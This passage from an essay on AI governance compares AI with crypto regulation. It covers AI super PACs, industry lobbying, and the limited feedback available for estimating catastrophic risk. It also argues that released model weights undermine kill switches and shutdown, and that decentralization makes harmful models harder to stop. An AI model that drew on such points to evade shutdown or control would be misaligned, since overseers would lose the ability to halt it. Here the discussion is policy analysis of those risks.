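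Of the first 28 candidates Leading the Future backed, 25 won their primaries, according to an article on the website of the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. That record may overstate the effect of the group's spending, because a super PAC can raise its success rate by backing candidates who were going to win anyway, which White says Fairshake regularly does.

*The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* (Piper, 2026) argued in June that crypto's playbook does not work for AI. Its example was Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's AI law, who gained support after the super PAC attacked him. Bores still lost his primary, but the November results fit the argument better. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost.

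A likely reason is that voters cared more about AI than about crypto. Bloomberg Government mentions their growing fear that AI would raise energy bills and take jobs. A candidate who sides with AI companies may upset many more constituents than one who sides with the crypto industry.

AI developers also asked for regulation earlier than crypto companies did, before any model had caused a catastrophe. They are therefore less likely to repeat crypto companies' delay in seeking regulation than their attempt to write it in their own favor, which Anthropic's October draft illustrates. The law on AI agents is likely to come late, because a customer who loses $810 has little reason to sue and no lobby to speak for her. Thousands of such losses may occur before a legislature acts.

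### Where the comparison fails

Roughly five companies build the most powerful models. They have employees, buildings and suppliers, so a government can supervise them much as it supervises large banks. It could never have done that with thousands of token projects whose founders used pseudonyms. With so few AI companies, someone is much more likely to be answerable, but a handful of executives also have an unusual amount of power.

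Many of those executives warn that their product could be catastrophic, which no crypto founder selling tokens in 2016 did. They have also supported rules that limit their own companies, so the warnings are not just marketing. But asking for regulation doesn't prove good faith. Sam Bankman-Fried urged Congress to regulate crypto while FTX was misusing its customers' deposits. The newsletter From the New World uses "SBF strategy" to mean lobbying for strict rules that spare the lobbyist and hurt competitors. The text of a proposed law is better evidence of what a company wants than its chief executive's speeches.

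The lack of feedback is a more serious difference. Beyer's 218 attacks came at a rate of about one a week, and each gave other projects something to fix. The gravest AI harms might come without any such series of smaller losses. If the chance of a catastrophe is $p$ each year, the chance of $n$ quiet years is $(1-p)^n$. The largest risk that still leaves a 5 percent chance of so many quiet years is

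$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

After four years without a catastrophe, an observer with no other evidence could not rule out, at 95 percent confidence, an annual risk as high as 53 percent. Lowering that bound to 1 percent would take about 300 years without a catastrophe. Observers do have other evidence, such as tests and near misses, but they can't learn from experience as crypto developers did.

Even in crypto, the frequent small losses were a poor guide to the largest. The Binance theft alone equaled 82 percent of the losses Beyer had counted over more than four years. Catalini and colleagues add that companies tend to spend too little on oversight because it is expensive and failures come later. They may underspend on preventing small errors by AI agents too, but those errors are frequent enough to count. Crypto's experience of learning from losses therefore applies better to agents than to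 catastrophic risk.

Released weights are the third difference. A model's weights are its adjustable numbers, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. Once a developer publishes the weights, it can never withdraw them. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) considers it fairly straightforward to shut down AI systems that run only in data centers, and much harder once they have spread to personal computers. An executive quoted in TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* objects that a kill switch depends on a central point of control, which no longer exists when people copy and modify the weights.

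Like released model weights, Tornado Cash's pools cannot be recalled, but they sit on a public ledger. Everyone can see the deposits, and an exchange can refuse money withdrawn from the pools. Someone running a copied model at home leaves no public record. An emergency decision about weights is only certain to work before their release, so it is more important to settle in advance who makes it.

### The case for a decentralized AI

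Some people draw the opposite lesson from crypto, that AI needs more of crypto's decentralization. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, grants that many leaders of the top AI companies are thoughtful but objects that "good intentions are not a governance system". In December 2025, Vitalik Buterin warned more broadly about power concentrating in states and corporations. One of his remedies, described in ForkLog's *Buterin Proposes ‘Adversarial Interoperability’ Strategy to Combat Monopolies*, is to build products that work with a dominant company's platform without its permission.

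Catalini and colleagues want technical guarantees that a company can't secretly alter an agent that somebody else relies on. Their worry is reasonable, and a public record of an agent's instructions and actions would help its owner check them. But they conclude that governing AI is "an infrastructure challenge, not a policy one", which repeats the error Lehdonvirta identified. People still have to decide what an agent's rules should be and what to do when they turn out to be bad, even if technology can prove that the agent followed them.

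In *Crypto was not made for humans* (2026), Haseeb Qureshi, who defended Arbitrum's freeze, expects AI agents to prefer smart contracts to legal ones. He admits that his own crypto fund signs legal contracts when it invests, because a judge will "do a reasonable thing" if something goes wrong. But an agent can check every line of a program in minutes, while it can't know which judge will hear a dispute or how long the case will take.

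That is an advantage for small, fast payments, but less of one when the program itself has a gap. An agent could correctly prove that the factoring contract pays 10 ether to anyone who submits two numbers whose product is 2,021, but someone could still collect the prize by submitting 1 and 2,021. Agents also have not shown much preference for crypto so far. Bloomberg reported that they spent $24 million a month through x402, but Catalini and colleagues put the figure at about $1.6 million after removing payments that seemed to exist only to inflate the total.

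Decentralization can also make it harder to hold anyone responsible, an objection that a student article from Bowdoin College raises against decentralized AI. Many people running their own models are safer from one company's bad decision than its customers are, but they are also much harder to stop if the model turns out to help with biological weapons. The case for decentralization is therefore strongest for models that are not very dangerous and for tools that let customers switch suppliers.

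### Did regulation push crypto abroad?

Another argument against strict AI rules is that strict crypto rules drove businesses abroad. China is the clearest example. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimates that China had nearly half the world's bitcoin mining in early 2021. China banned mining that spring, and its measured share fell to about zero by July. Much of the industry moved to the United States and Kazakhstan. But within months, miners working in secret had brought China's share back to around a fifth.

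American companies moved some of their business as well. In 2023, while it was fighting the SEC, Coinbase opened an exchange in Bermuda to sell customers outside the United States contracts that it could not easily sell at home. But companies also move for better rules. When FTX moved from Hong Kong to the Bahamas in 2021, it praised the country's new crypto law. After FTX collapsed in 2022, light supervision left its customers worse protected than those of its Japanese subsidiary, which was more strictly regulated.

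AI developers would find it harder to move abroad than a token project, because they need data centers, electricity and scarce chips. They could still train a model in another country, and a rule that only one country enforces would give them a reason to. That risk is a better argument for clear rules and international agreement than for leaving developers alone.

Adam Thierer makes a related case for "soft law" in a 2022 essay for the Technology Liberation Front, arguing that statutes can't keep up with AI and that voluntary standards should usually come first. He points to privacy officers, whose professional association had more than 50,000 trained members by 2019, and to a survey that found 634 soft law programs for AI. That count doesn't show whether organizations kept the promises they made in these programs. Thierer also relies on consumer agencies, product recalls and lawsuits to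 deal with harm afterwards, so his proposal keeps the courts that "code is law" tried to do without.

### Communities that governed themselves

A list of crypto disasters can make self-government look hopeless, because people rarely write about the projects that worked. Beyer cites an earlier study of 23,327 smart contracts that tools had flagged as vulnerable, which found that thieves had exploited fewer than 2 percent of them. The refinery rules that followed Chevron's fire also suggest that the patterns are not unique to crypto. In hindsight, it is easy to notice the warnings that came true, such as those about The DAO, and forget the ones that did not.

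A fairer test includes technical communities that governed themselves well. The Internet Engineering Task Force has written many of the internet's basic standards since 1986. It has no formal members and takes no binding votes. Each working group's chair judges whether there is "rough consensus", meaning the group has dealt with every serious objection, even if some people still disagree.

Engineers at the Internet Engineering Task Force supplemented goodwill with institutional safeguards, most of which they wrote without a regulator. In 1992 a senior committee tried to choose the successor to the internet's main protocol, and engineers revolted because they thought it had ignored them. The organization then moved the power to approve standards to another body and gave the job of picking leaders to a committee chosen mostly by lot from active volunteers. Anyone who thinks a decision was wrong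 can appeal through several levels. Participants must disclose patents that they or their employers hold on a proposal.

Browser makers have punished a company for breaking their rules. Browsers rely on firms called certificate authorities to confirm that a website is genuine. In 2011 a hacker obtained false certificates from one such firm, DigiNotar in the Netherlands, including one for Google. The major browsers soon stopped accepting DigiNotar's certificates, and the firm went bankrupt within a month. The browser makers didn't need a court order, but the punishment worked only because a few large companies controlled most browsers.

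These communities had advantages that most DAOs lacked. A network that ignores an internet standard mainly cuts itself off, so everyone has a reason to cooperate. The engineers had no treasury that an attacker could take by winning a vote. The people who wrote the standards also ran the networks and suffered when something broke.

Companies that write standards for agents' payments and identities are in a similar position, because their products have to work together. They could adopt appeals and disclosure rules without waiting for Congress, and payment networks could refuse agents that break those rules. The developers of the most powerful models, however, are rivals who may gain by releasing first, and many of the people a dangerous model could harm have no say in its release. Self-government has a much weaker record under those conditions.
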